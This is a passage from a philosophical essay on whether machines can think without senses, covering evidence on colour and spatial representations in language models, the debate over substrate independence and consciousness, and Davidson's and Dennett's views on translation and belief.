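- *Concept empiricism* makes sensory representations part of our concepts. This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Chalmers reads the evidence as showing that human brains use both sensory and abstract formats, with mathematics mostly in the abstract one. Even Lawrence Barsalou, who defends the strong version for humans, allows that AI systems might have concepts of another kind.
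- *Externalism* makes the content of a thought depend on the thinker's surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where a different liquid looks and behaves just like water. People there who say "water" are thinking about that liquid. It is hard to tell a similar story about "two plus two is four".
- *The extended mind* thesis counts tools, such as a notebook, as parts of a person's thinking. Chalmers himself argued for it with Andy Clark, by comparing notebooks with processes inside the head. The comparison assumes that some thinking happens without tools.
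- *Embodied* and *enactive* theories make bodily processes or movement part of thinking. Arithmetic may well require mental acts, but it doesn't obviously require a body that can move.

Chalmers calls these arguments quick and far from conclusive, and a follower of Harnad has a good reply to the main one. When we imagine the computer judging that one plus one is two, we may have imagined only a machine going through a series of states, and supplied the meaning ourselves, because the same row of switches can stand for a number or a letter.

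Chalmers answers that abstract concepts get their content largely from their role in the thinker's own psychology. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue for a similar view in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, but they offer conceptual role as an alternative to reference, whereas Chalmers thinks that a pure thinker's thoughts can be true or false of the world. The idea works best for numbers. If a state comes after "one" and before "three" and behaves correctly in every sum, there is a good case that it means "two", since there is little more to being two than that. The idea works less well for red, because being red seems, to anyone who has seen it, to involve more than a place in a pattern.

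### What a pure thinker could explain

Chalmers's account of what such a mind could think is the most specific proposal available of a route to understanding that differs from ours.

| Subject | What a pure thinker could grasp | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Number and logic | Arithmetic, "and", "exist", "therefore" | Perhaps some of geometry |
| Cause | Cause, law and chance | Causes it can see or feel at work |
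| Itself | "I think, therefore I am" | Any awareness of a body |
| Colour and pain | Their mathematical structure | What red looks like and how pain feels |
| Space | Space as physics describes it | Space as we perceive it |
| Particular things | "The thing that causes this thought" | "This" and "that" for things it perceives |

If the pure thinker can observe its own thoughts, it could also get a concept of time by noticing that one follows another, and even develop a small science of what causes its thoughts. It could suppose that there are quantities q, r and s, related by certain laws, and work out what would follow.

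Its grasp of the outside world would be mainly *structural*. It would know how things relate to one another, but would lack the acquaintance with some of them that perception gives us. Chalmers compares it to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room. Structural knowledge can amount to very little. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman argued against Bertrand Russell that a purely logical description of the world's structure fits almost any world with enough things in it. Chalmers avoids this objection, at least in part, by counting cause and law as structural concepts.

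A pure thinker cannot tell us anything, so Chalmers also describes a *pure thinker/talker*, which can understand and produce language but has no other senses. Language greatly expands what it can think about. Most of us can think about Barack Obama without having met him, because our use of his name traces back to him through other people, and a thinker/talker could do the same. It could even think of someone as "that person" by picking up the phrase from a speaker who is looking at them.

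If a mind without senses explained why a driver braked, it could say that the light changed, that drivers have learned a rule about the light, and that pressing the pedal slowed the car at a certain rate. The number, the cause and the inference would mean the same to it as to us. It would leave out how the red looked and how the driver's neck hurt afterwards, and it could not pick out "this light" by looking. A human listener could supply all of that from their own experience. We would therefore find such a mind easier to understand than it would find us, because humans already have most of the concepts Chalmers gives it. It might still build structures from those concepts that are too large for a person to follow, but its lack of senses would not be the reason.

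### Colour and direction in models trained on text

These thought experiments have a rough counterpart in text-only language models, which researchers can compare with people and with models that also learn from pictures. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if a system trained only on text ends up with measurably the same concepts as one with access to the world, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters to those concepts.

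Colour makes a good test because scientists have mapped how similar colours look to people. In the standard map, CIELAB, each colour is a point in three dimensions, and the distance between two points reflects how different the colours look. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues took names that 51 people had given to 330 colour chips, put them into sentences such as "the skirt is red", and recorded the activations of three early language models. They then checked whether pairs of the 18 most common names that were close together in CIELAB were also close together in the models' activations. The rank correlation peaked between 0.13 and 0.33, depending on the model and the sentences, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

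Abdou and colleagues got a much stronger result with a second method, which fitted a simple linear map from the activations to the colours. For one model, BERT, the map explained 76 percentage points more of the variation in colour than a map fitted to shuffled colours. However, simple counts of which words occur near each colour word did almost as well, at 70 to 72 points. Evidently, a very simple method could find much of the structure of colour in the text.

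*Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) tested whether language models could apply direction words to small grids made of text characters. In each grid, the position of one special character illustrated a word such as "left" or "north". After a few examples, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could label new grids and use direction words that the examples had left out, which smaller models could not do. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) reports that GPT-3 managed this even when the whole grid world was rotated, so that the usual associations of "north" would have been misleading. Chalmers cites these studies as evidence that text-only and multimodal models represent colours and directions in nearly the same way.

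Newer results are less favourable. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) compared the overall pattern of similarities between colours in five text-only models with the pattern in CIELAB, scoring the match from 0 to 1. In samples of 122 English colour descriptions, each model's best layer scored between 0.20 and 0.26, and its last layer between 0.08 and 0.17. Descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", reached 0.31 to 0.41, while those without one, such as "dull teal", reached no more than 0.10. The patterns matched better between languages, with scores across these models and a sixth with vision that began at 0.56 to 0.71 and fell to between 0.29 and 0.56 by the last layer. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models have learned more about how people describe colours than about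 how colours look.

The old and new findings conflict less than they seem. Loyola and colleagues also trained probes, one of which sorted warm colours from cool ones with 96.7 per cent accuracy. In both studies, a fitted tool could extract much about colour, but the overall arrangement of the activations matched human perception only weakly. A text-only model apparently contains a usable map of colour, along with much other information about the same words. Neither study altered the map to test whether the models use it.

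Language models handle some direction tasks better than others. *SpatialText* (2026), a test that uses only written descriptions, found that models did well on north and south but poorly on left and right from somebody's viewpoint. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) trained a small model on questions about a lake. The model was then almost perfect on several new wordings, but got every question wrong when the lake was changed to a sea. It had learned to give the opposite direction whatever the layout. That is correct on the north shore of a lake, where the water is to the south, but wrong on the north coast of an island, where the water is to the north. This shows how a small model can go wrong after narrow training, but it is little evidence of what larger models can learn.

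*Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) comes closer to showing that a model uses its spatial representations. The researchers presented each scene to a vision model both as a picture and as text, and to the language model inside it as text only. When they pushed the vision model's activations along directions estimated from artificial scenes, its answers about real photographs improved in most settings.

### How far pictures close the gap

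Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, looked beyond colour and space. They had four models rate about 4,400 words on scales that people had already used. Some scales, such as how exciting a word is, had no direct link with the senses. Others measured how much people experience a thing through each of six senses, or through actions with each of five body parts. The table gives the number of scales on which the researchers found no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

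| Model | Learned from pictures | Other scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 was largest on the scales most closely related to vision, which suggests that training on images helped. But Gemini was also trained on images, and it did not match people on any of the sensory scales. The models also differed in ways other than their exposure to images.

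Newer models still differ from people in what they associate with words. Chlapanis and colleagues asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list properties or situations that they associated with abstract words such as "justice". They sorted the answers into sensory, emotional, social and purely verbal ones, and compared the mix for each word with people's answers. The best model's correlation with people was 0.38, against an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did, and neither greater size nor training on images closed the gap. When the researchers asked for ratings on named scales instead, the best model came within about 0.1 of the human figure. The models therefore contain a good deal of information about how people experience these things, but use it differently when they list their own associations.

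People can also teach a model this knowledge without giving it any new sense. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of how they experience words through the senses and through action. The model, which has no body, learned to predict what people with bodies report. On English words held out for testing, its match with the human pattern of similarities rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the model also got better at predicting which body parts people associate with a word.

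### Thought without senses, or borrowed senses?

Everything that a text-only model knows about colour comes from people who could see, or from others who learned from them. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that such models avoid the grounding problem rather than solve it, because human authors have already connected the words with the world. Chalmers agrees that these models have an indirect sort of sensory grounding. The experiments therefore do not show that a mind could discover the structure of colour if no one had ever seen colour.

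Whether a mind needs senses of its own to use information is a separate question from where that information came from. Xu and colleagues cite research in which people born with little or no sight had concepts of colour much like those of sighted people. They too had learned about colour partly from what others said, and nobody concludes that they aren't really thinking about it. The comparison has limits, since blind people have other senses and a body. Still, it shows that a mind that already thinks can use information from others to think about a subject.

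The line between text and senses is also less sharp in a machine than in a person. A multimodal model receives a picture as a string of numbers, and someone could write out the same numbers as text for a text-only model. Chalmers asks why one model should count as seeing and the other as reading when the processing may be almost the same. He leans towards saying that a text-only model that handled those numbers well would be sensing, in a way. If so, researchers cannot isolate the effect of senses just by comparing models trained with and without images.

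A better test would use material that does not come from anyone's senses. The small networks that learned clock arithmetic come close, since their data consisted of numbers and they found a general procedure for adding them without any description of the visible world. However, they still received inputs, so they are not examples of thinking without input, and few people would say that they think at all.

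## Whether the material of a mind matters

Some philosophers argue that a digital computer could never think or be conscious, whatever it could do, because of what it is made of. Their opponents defend *substrate independence*, the thesis that the same mind could exist in different materials if they were organised in the right way.

The two sides often argue about different things. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, distinguishes intelligence, which is what a system can do, from conscious experience. Some arguments about a mind's material concern both, and others concern only consciousness. Their conclusions also differ in strength. An argument might show that a silicon mind is impossible, that it would require far too many resources to run, or only that it would work differently from a human one.

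### One pain in many kinds of body

In the 1950s some philosophers proposed that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. Pain, for example, might simply be the firing of certain nerve fibres. Hilary Putnam objected in 1967 that mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, although their nervous systems differ greatly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out his argument in three steps:

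1. Some kinds of mental state can occur in physically different systems. (This claim is *multiple realisability*.)
2. If a kind of mental state can occur in physically different systems, it is not identical with any one kind of physical state.
3. So some kinds of mental state are not identical with any one kind of physical state.

In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the argument to whole sciences. Economists have laws about payments, and a payment may be a coin changing hands, a signature on a cheque or an altered entry in a bank's records. Each payment is a physical event, but payments share no physical property that would let a physicist state the economist's law. Fodor thought the same was true of psychology. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn later gave the example of an American who sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows what this person saw and what they want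 can predict that the next digit will be 1. A description of the nerve impulses and muscle movements would fit only one way of learning the number and one way of dialling it, so it would not capture the rule that covers everybody.

*Functionalism* explains how such different systems could share a mental state. On this view, a state is pain because of its role, which is to be caused by injury and to cause a belief that something hurts, a wish for it to stop, and behaviour such as crying out. Any state with that role is pain, just as any device that catches mice is a mousetrap. *Computational functionalism* adds that the relevant organisation is a computation. Different machines can run the same computation, so a mind could run on silicon. These arguments apply to beliefs and intentions as well as pain, so they concern both intelligence and consciousness.

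David Lewis replied to Putnam in 1969 that pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, just as the winning lottery number can be 61 one week and 3 the next. Physicists treat temperature the same way. In a gas it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but a vacuum, which has no molecules, can also have a temperature. Lewis's reply defends a version of the view that pain is a brain state, but it gives no reason to think that silicon could not have a pain state too.

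Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, reports a more damaging reply by William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale. Human and octopus brains have a lot in common if we describe them as loosely as we describe pain. If we describe pain as closely as we describe brains, it probably differs between humans and octopuses too. Multiple realisability may therefore seem obvious only because philosophers compare a loose description of the mind with a close description of the body.

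### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

David Chalmers's argument starts from a single human brain, so it avoids comparing species. Suppose surgeons replace one of your neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron would have. The neurons around it receive the same signals as before, so the rest of your brain works as it did and you behave the same. The surgeons continue until only chips remain, and at every stage you say that you are conscious and have noticed no change. If your experience had disappeared, either it vanished when the surgeons replaced some particular neuron, which seems arbitrary, or it faded while you kept saying that colours looked as bright as ever. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that the silicon brain would be conscious.

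This argument supports a conclusion only about consciousness. It assumes that the chips can do everything the neurons did, which means the silicon brain would be as intelligent as the original. According to Seth, the philosopher Ned Block objects that the argument also assumes what it should prove. If experience depends on living tissue, it would change during the procedure, and people do not always notice when their experience changes.

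Cao disputes the assumption about the chips. Her argument concerns the brain's organisation, so it bears on intelligence as well as consciousness. Neurons do much more than pass on electrical pulses. Nitric oxide, one of the brain's chemical signals, moves freely through cell membranes, and a replacement would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Supporting cells called glia also influence neurons. Seth adds that some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging forms of oxygen. A chip would have to reproduce this firing even though it doesn't need the protection. Jeremy Pober and Eric Schwitzgebel find these objections persuasive in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, although they think that consciousness can occur in other materials.

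A computer could in theory simulate all this chemistry. But Cao points out that simulating less than a millisecond of a single interaction between two proteins takes an enormous amount of computation. Simulating a whole brain this way could require so much more that it would be physically impossible in the time and space available.

This is good evidence that nobody could build an exact working copy of a brain in silicon, but much weaker evidence that a mind needs such a copy. Caffeine changes how neurons respond by blocking receptors for adenosine, one of their chemical signals, yet people who drink coffee can still do arithmetic and remember their names. Some of the detail must be unnecessary, and Cao's examples do not establish how much. She is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing narrow abilities under restricted conditions, and counts some neural networks as relatively successful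 cases.

### The Chinese room

John Searle thought that no program could produce understanding merely by running, even if it behaved perfectly. In 1980 he imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, looks up the characters by shape and passes out the ones the book prescribes. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle argued that he would be doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

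Many critics reply that Searle is only one part of the system. A single neuron does not understand English either, and the understanding may belong to the whole room, including the rule book. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. The critics can reply that the memorised program might amount to a second mind in his head, one that understands Chinese even though he doesn't.

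Other critics asked what would happen if the program reproduced the activity of a Chinese speaker's brain, neuron by neuron. Searle imagined doing this with water pipes whose valves open and close to match the firing of each neuron. He thought the pipes would copy the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to cause understanding. In his view, this power is biological, like digestion, which a computer can simulate without digesting anything. He allowed that some other material might have the same power, but because of its physical properties rather than because it ran the right program.

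If Searle is right, computation alone cannot produce understanding, whether it runs on silicon or on neurons. His claim covers understanding as well as experience, but it relies heavily on the comparison with digestion. A simulated stomach digests no food, but a simulated calculator does add, because adding is just getting from some numbers to another in the right way. Functionalists think understanding is more like addition, while Searle thought it was more like digestion. The Chinese room thought experiment does not show which view is right, and Searle never identified the power he thought enables brains to understand.

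### The cost of running a mind

Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, argues that substrate independence is false because real information processing depends on energy, and the use of energy depends on materials. Philosophers usually treat computation as abstract, with no need for electricity, and he argues that this omits an essential requirement.

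Thagard concedes that the argument is not strictly deductive, because "depends on" may not carry over from one step to the next. The premises also apply to cash registers, which need different amounts of energy depending on whether they use gears or transistors, but both kinds add. He does have a good point about speed. An animal that takes an hour to recognise a predator is not performing the same function as one that recognises it in time to escape. Energy limits speed, so a material that uses energy badly may be unable to do the job.

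A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Thagard cites a 2020 estimate that an artificial network of the same size would need half a gigawatt on the computers of the time, which is 25 million times as much and about the output of a nuclear power station. Better designs use less. IBM's TrueNorth, a chip loosely modelled on the brain, has a million artificial neurons and uses 70 milliwatts. At that rate, 86 billion artificial neurons, the number of neurons in a human brain, would need about 6 kilowatts, not counting connections between chips. They would be far simpler than real neurons, but the comparison suggests that Thagard has shown such a network to be inefficient, not impossible. He concludes only that substrate independence fails in some important real cases, and he allows that engineers might achieve full artificial intelligence by ignoring how human minds work.

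In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta develops the point about efficiency into a stronger argument. She calls a system *practically medium independent* if it has a formal description that accounts for everything the system has been observed to do and that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material. Existing network models of brain areas are feasible to implement but leave out most of what those areas can do. A description that included every molecule might leave nothing out, but nobody could run it.

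She expects this to remain true because of how evolution works. A forearm used as a signal carries one bit if it can only be up or down, but three bits if an observer can tell eight angles apart. The eight-angle code relies on the way an arm bends, so it would not work on a light switch. Food was scarce for our ancestors and neurons use a lot of energy, so evolution would have favoured brains that put as many of their physical properties as possible to use. Digital engineers instead use only two ranges of voltage, and they use energy to stop everything else, such as heat, from interfering.

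Selection readily exploits the material it works with, as an experiment that Seth describes shows. The researcher Adrian Thompson used a program that imitates evolution to find layouts for reconfigurable chips. Some of the successful layouts relied on how far certain components were from the power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room, so a copy of the circuit diagram would not have captured how those chips worked.

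Chirimuuta concludes that digital hardware cannot feasibly support human-like artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that achieves the whole set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, by approximating the brain's own procedures. The philosopher Zoe Drayson objects that computation is by definition the implementation of a formal system. The properties of neural tissue affect how the brain implements that system, but the computation is no more tied to neural tissue than an electronic computer's is to its circuits. Chirimuuta replies that people built digital computers to implement formal systems, whereas nobody has shown that brains implement any. Neuroscientists simplify the brain when they leave its chemistry out of a model, and such a model does not prove that the brain contains a corresponding formal system. Even if it did contain one, running that system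 outside the brain might take a data centre the size of Asia.

Chirimuuta's reply to Drayson is convincing, but her step from efficiency to necessity is less so. If some of the brain's details exist because they save energy, a machine with plenty of energy could do without them and use more components. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists still disagree about how much detail a model can omit, and cites a greatly simplified model of part of the cortex that performed surprisingly well. She also says that researchers have yet to estimate the resources needed to simulate the chemical signalling in a circuit of neurons. Until they do, her argument establishes that copying the brain would be very inefficient, and makes it plausible but not certain that it would take too many resources to be practical.

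### Living matter and experience

Seth's *biological naturalism* is a view only about consciousness. He thinks only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He does not require life to be carbon-based, and he does not deny that machines can be intelligent.

Much of Seth's case consists of doubts about computational functionalism. Engineers keep programs separate from hardware so that software can outlast any particular computer, but this separation requires constant error correction, which uses energy. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has contrasted this with *mortal* computation, which is inseparable from the hardware that performs it. Seth reasons that brains are efficient, so if they compute at all, their computations are probably mortal, and conventional computers may be unable to run them. He says that these arguments do not disprove computational functionalism.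 He thinks AI is unlikely to become conscious if it develops as it has so far, but that conscious AI becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

In the talk *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru argue that brains lack the layer that separates the program from the circuits in a conventional computer. That layer is a fixed set of basic instructions, and it lets a programmer ignore the circuits. In brains, by contrast, some neurons send smoothly varying voltages, which carry more information for less energy than pulses do. Dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive signals, respond to the order in which signals arrive. Electric fields produced by groups of neurons change how readily other neurons fire. Milinkovic and Aru therefore think one could not write down the brain's algorithm at any level and treat the rest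 as mere hardware.

Milinkovic and other colleagues have also measured how closely small-scale and large-scale brain activity depend on each other. The dependence was stronger during wakefulness than in deep sleep or under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon, which fits the idea that consciousness requires different scales to work together. But it was also weaker in REM sleep, when people often have vivid dreams, so it is an imperfect indicator of experience. Milinkovic and Aru think artificial consciousness may need a different kind of hardware, though they do not claim it is impossible. They regard the features they describe as at best necessary for consciousness. Their evidence shows a difference between brains and computers, but the connection with consciousness is still a conjecture. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* notes that a physical difference alone does not show that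 biology is necessary, because a physically different process may perform a similar function.

Block has looked for a reason the difference might matter. On the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape, he distinguished *phenomenal* consciousness, which is what an experience is like, from *access* consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, deciding and reporting. He thinks machines could have access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness. In a 2025 article he suggested that phenomenal consciousness may depend on what carries out the brain's computations as well as on the computations themselves. One candidate is the chemical signalling between neurons. According to *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post about the article, Block admits that a breakthrough is needed to explain why biology would be crucial. Chemical signals let one neuron inhibit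 another, for instance, but electrical connections can do that too. The post also argues that if the chemistry matters because of its effects, something else might have the same effects, and if it matters apart from any effects, it is hard to see how a scientist could test the claim.

Block asks whether consciousness depends on the role a process plays or on the material that plays that role. But Chirimuuta says in her lecture abstract *Evidencing Biological Naturalism* that the two are so closely connected in living, conscious beings that nobody can separate them.

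In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel (2026) divides biological naturalists into two groups. One group thinks that computers will never be able to do everything that conscious animals do, perhaps because some of it requires a metabolism. They have to name an ability that consciousness requires and show that computers cannot have it. Schwitzgebel doubts that they can, because most of the abilities that leading theories emphasise, such as monitoring one's own mental states, seem possible for a computer. Anyone in this group who thinks that frogs are conscious also has to hold that no ordinary computer could do everything a frog does.

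Others think a computer could do everything a conscious animal does, and do it in broadly the same way, yet feel nothing. Schwitzgebel cannot rule this out, but he thinks it needs an argument. It implies that two systems could learn, cooperate, plan and describe themselves equally well even if only one was conscious, so consciousness would make no important psychological difference. He suggests reading Searle as holding this view, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith as expecting computers to fall short in what they can do. Block seems to explore both possibilities.

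The distinction affects what could count as evidence. Each new thing computers learn to do leaves fewer abilities that they might be unable to acquire. But no ability would count against the view that a computer would feel nothing even if it performed perfectly.

### Minds on other planets

Pober and Schwitzgebel argue that consciousness can occur in other materials without relying on the replacement of neurons. Their argument has three premises:

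- The universe contains, at some time or other, at least a thousand species capable of complex goals, communication and cooperation.
- These species differ substantially in what they are made of.
- Some of the species made of different materials are conscious.

The observable universe has about a trillion galaxies, so the figure of a thousand amounts to one such species for every billion galaxies. In one survey, the median scientific estimate was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy. Pober and Schwitzgebel use chemistry to support the claim about materials. For example, life in clouds of sulphuric acid like those on Venus might still use carbon chains but combine them with silicon, whereas life on Earth combines them with elements such as oxygen and nitrogen.

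The claim that some of these species are conscious rests on what Pober and Schwitzgebel call the Copernican Principle of Consciousness. Astronomers assume, unless they have contrary evidence, that the Earth has no special place in the universe. Pober and Schwitzgebel think we should likewise assume that we are not special among behaviourally sophisticated species in being conscious. If only 2 per cent of those species were conscious, we would be strikingly lucky to be in that 2 per cent. We would need a further reason to think that all the conscious species share our chemistry.

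One could object that it took no luck for us to find ourselves among the conscious species, however few there were, because only conscious beings can notice that they are conscious. This weakens the appeal to luck, but it does not explain why, of all the chemistries that can support clever behaviour, ours should be the one that produces experience. Block would object that similarity to humans is the only sufficient ground we have for attributing consciousness to anything else. Pober and Schwitzgebel think this gives too much weight to the one case we know.

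Even if the argument succeeds, it does not automatically extend to computers, since an alien with unfamiliar chemistry is still alive. Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about computers. Pober thinks we should assume that today's chips cannot be conscious until we have a reason to think otherwise. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept that consciousness does not need our own material, we have no good reason to exclude silicon in particular, provided it can support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour. Both accept that *humanlike* consciousness may require something very like human neurons, and they argue for consciousness of other kinds.

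### The same organisation or a different one

If substrate independence is true, a silicon system organised like a human mind would understand what a human understands. This does not imply that a system organised differently would understand anything. Nobody designed today's language models as copies of the brain, so a functionalist cannot conclude that they understand just because a silicon system could. The functionalist has to find out whether states inside the models play the roles that beliefs and inferences play in people.

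The answer depends on how much detail the role includes. If believing that it is raining only requires a state that is caused by reports of rain and leads to advice about umbrellas, very different systems could have the belief. If it also requires most of what happens in a person's brain when they hear the rain, only a close copy of a human could. Looking at a system's answers will not settle this. As Cao points out, a chess move is the same whether a voice announces it, a screen displays it or a hand moves the piece, but that doesn't show that the process that chose the move could take place in different materials.

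People who think that the brain's processes depend on their material have even more reason to expect a capable computer to work differently from a brain. If digital hardware cannot feasibly run those processes, a digital system that performs tasks people perform by understanding must do so in some other way. Chirimuuta accepts this. She allows that neural networks may already process information in an alien way that could deserve to be called intelligent, but she denies that this captures the essence of human intelligence.

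Both sides can therefore agree that a machine reaches its conclusions in its own way and still disagree about whether it understands them. Searle holds that it does not, because it only runs a program. Seth can call it intelligent and doubt that it is conscious, and a functionalist will want to know more about how it works before answering. None of these positions makes the machine's method impossible to explain. A slide rule and a digital circuit multiply by different methods, and people can follow both.

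## Whether there can be concepts humans cannot translate

People can follow both a slide rule and a digital circuit because they already have the concepts needed, such as length, addition and carrying. A machine would be harder to follow if its method relied on a distinction nobody had a concept for, and how much harder would depend on why nobody had the concept.

Humans might be unable to translate a concept only because they don't have it yet. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on interpretability, gives the example of a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with some electronics and struggles to explain how they work. Nobody alive then had the concept of an electric current, but their descendants learned it. Humans might instead be able to learn a concept only in part. They could say roughly what it covers and predict many of the cases, but some cases would always surprise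 them. Or they might never be able to learn it at all, just as a monkey presumably can't learn the concept of an electron. Examples of concepts that people lacked for a while are easy to find, but they don't show that any concept is permanently out of reach.

### Davidson on untranslatable languages

Philosophers and anthropologists often speak of *conceptual schemes*, the systems of categories through which a person, a culture or a period organises experience. If two schemes differ enough, the beliefs of people who use one supposedly have no counterparts in the other. The philosopher Donald Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that nobody can make good sense of this idea. He noticed that its defenders tend to undermine their own case. For example, the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that the Hopi language contains a view of the world too foreign to be matched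 with English, but he used English to convey what Hopi sentences meant.

To make the idea precise, Davidson treated a scheme as a set of languages that people can translate into one another. English and French would then share a scheme, and a different scheme would belong to a language we could not fully translate. We might be unable to translate any significant range of its sentences, or we might be able to translate only some of them.

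Suppose that visitors from another planet make noises at one another, and after decades linguists cannot translate any of them. We might call the noises a language because the visitors use them to warn, promise and ask. But to find out that a noise is a warning about fire, we have to work out what the visitor believes and intends, and we can hardly attribute such detailed beliefs without translating some of the noises. Davidson thought that this quick argument reached the right conclusion but came close to simply making translatability part of the definition of a language, so he looked for another test that an untranslatable language could pass.

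One proposed example of a language we could not translate involves a chain of translators. We might translate Saturnian into English, and the Saturnians might translate Plutonian into Saturnian, although nobody could translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. They might tell us so, but if what they produced made no sense to us, we would have reason to doubt our translation of Saturnian.

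Another proposal was that a language is whatever organises the world or fits our experience of it. Davidson replied that organising a closet means arranging the things in it, such as shoes and shirts. Likewise, a language that organises the world must pick out things in it, and if we can tell which things, we can start translating. He also argued that a theory that fits all possible evidence is true, so the test for a foreign scheme is whether it is "largely true but not translatable".

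Davidson denied that we understand truth separately from translation. He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield a statement like this for every sentence:

"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The right-hand side translates the sentence on the left. Davidson thought that without the translation, we no longer know what we mean by calling the sentence true. This is the most doubtful step in the argument, because a child can reasonably believe that a physicist's lecture is mostly true without being able to restate any of it. Davidson could reply that the child relies on adults who understand the lecture, and that unless humanity trusts the Saturnians, it has no one to rely on in the same way.

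Partial failure of translation needs a different argument. A ketch and a yawl are sailing boats that differ mainly in where the smaller mast stands. If a ketch sails past and your friend admires the "yawl", your friend has either misjudged the mast's position or uses the word differently from you. If your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, you conclude that they use the word differently, because you assume that you both see the same boat. With an unknown language, an interpreter has to assume much more. At first the interpreter knows only which sentences the speakers accept. Nobody can work out what those sentences mean without knowing what the speakers believe, or what they believe without knowing what the sentences mean. The interpreter therefore has to assume that the speakers are right about most things, by the interpreter's own standards. Philosophers call this the *principle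 of charity*. Any difference in concepts can show up only against a background of agreement, and even then we could call it a difference of opinion instead.

If Davidson's argument works, we could never have grounds for saying that a machine speaks a language made up entirely of concepts that humans cannot have. The argument does allow a few such concepts in a language that we mostly understand. Davidson accepted that one language may have a predicate with no match in another, and said that we can make sense of such gaps because we can translate so much of what surrounds them. Language models seem to fit this case. They answer in English and largely agree with us about what the world contains, so the argument does not rule out that they could have some distinctions that nobody else has.

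Their good English doesn't prove that they lack such distinctions, either. Davidson imagined an official who makes people stop using words for thoughts and feelings and talk about their brain states instead. For all the official can tell, people may use the new words to mean what the old ones meant. Equally, a change in meaning could go unnoticed if the words stayed the same.

Researchers who study neural networks also have evidence that Davidson's interpreter lacks, since the interpreter hears only which sentences a speaker accepts. Probes and interventions can give researchers reason to call a pattern in a network a representation before anyone can put it into words. Davidson might refuse to call the pattern a concept, but it would still affect the network's behaviour.

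### Dennett on whose beliefs they are

In Davidson's account, translation and the attribution of beliefs depend on each other. In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) started from prediction instead and asked what it takes for a system to have beliefs.

Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, you use its material and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, you assume it will do what its makers designed it to do, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, you treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For instance, you might predict that a chess computer won't take your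 knight because it knows it would later lose its rook. Dennett held that for a system to really have beliefs, it is enough that this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in great variety.

An obvious objection is that the strategy also works on furniture. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and then correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett replied that we already knew the lectern wouldn't move and made up the beliefs to fit, so the strategy didn't help us predict anything.

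Even an observer who could predict everything from physics would miss something real if it never noticed the patterns in behavior that we describe as beliefs. Dennett imagined Martians who can predict every movement on Earth from the motions of particles. A Martian and a human both listen as a woman takes a phone call from someone who is coming home within the hour, bringing the boss to dinner and stopping for wine. Both predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle, but the Martian must calculate a vast number of events, including the moment when the driver slows down at a junction and avoids a crash. The human can skip these calculations by taking the intentional stance, which means predicting what people will do from their beliefs and desires. We can choose whether to take this stance, but whether it succeeds is a matter of fact that depends on a real pattern in what people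 do.

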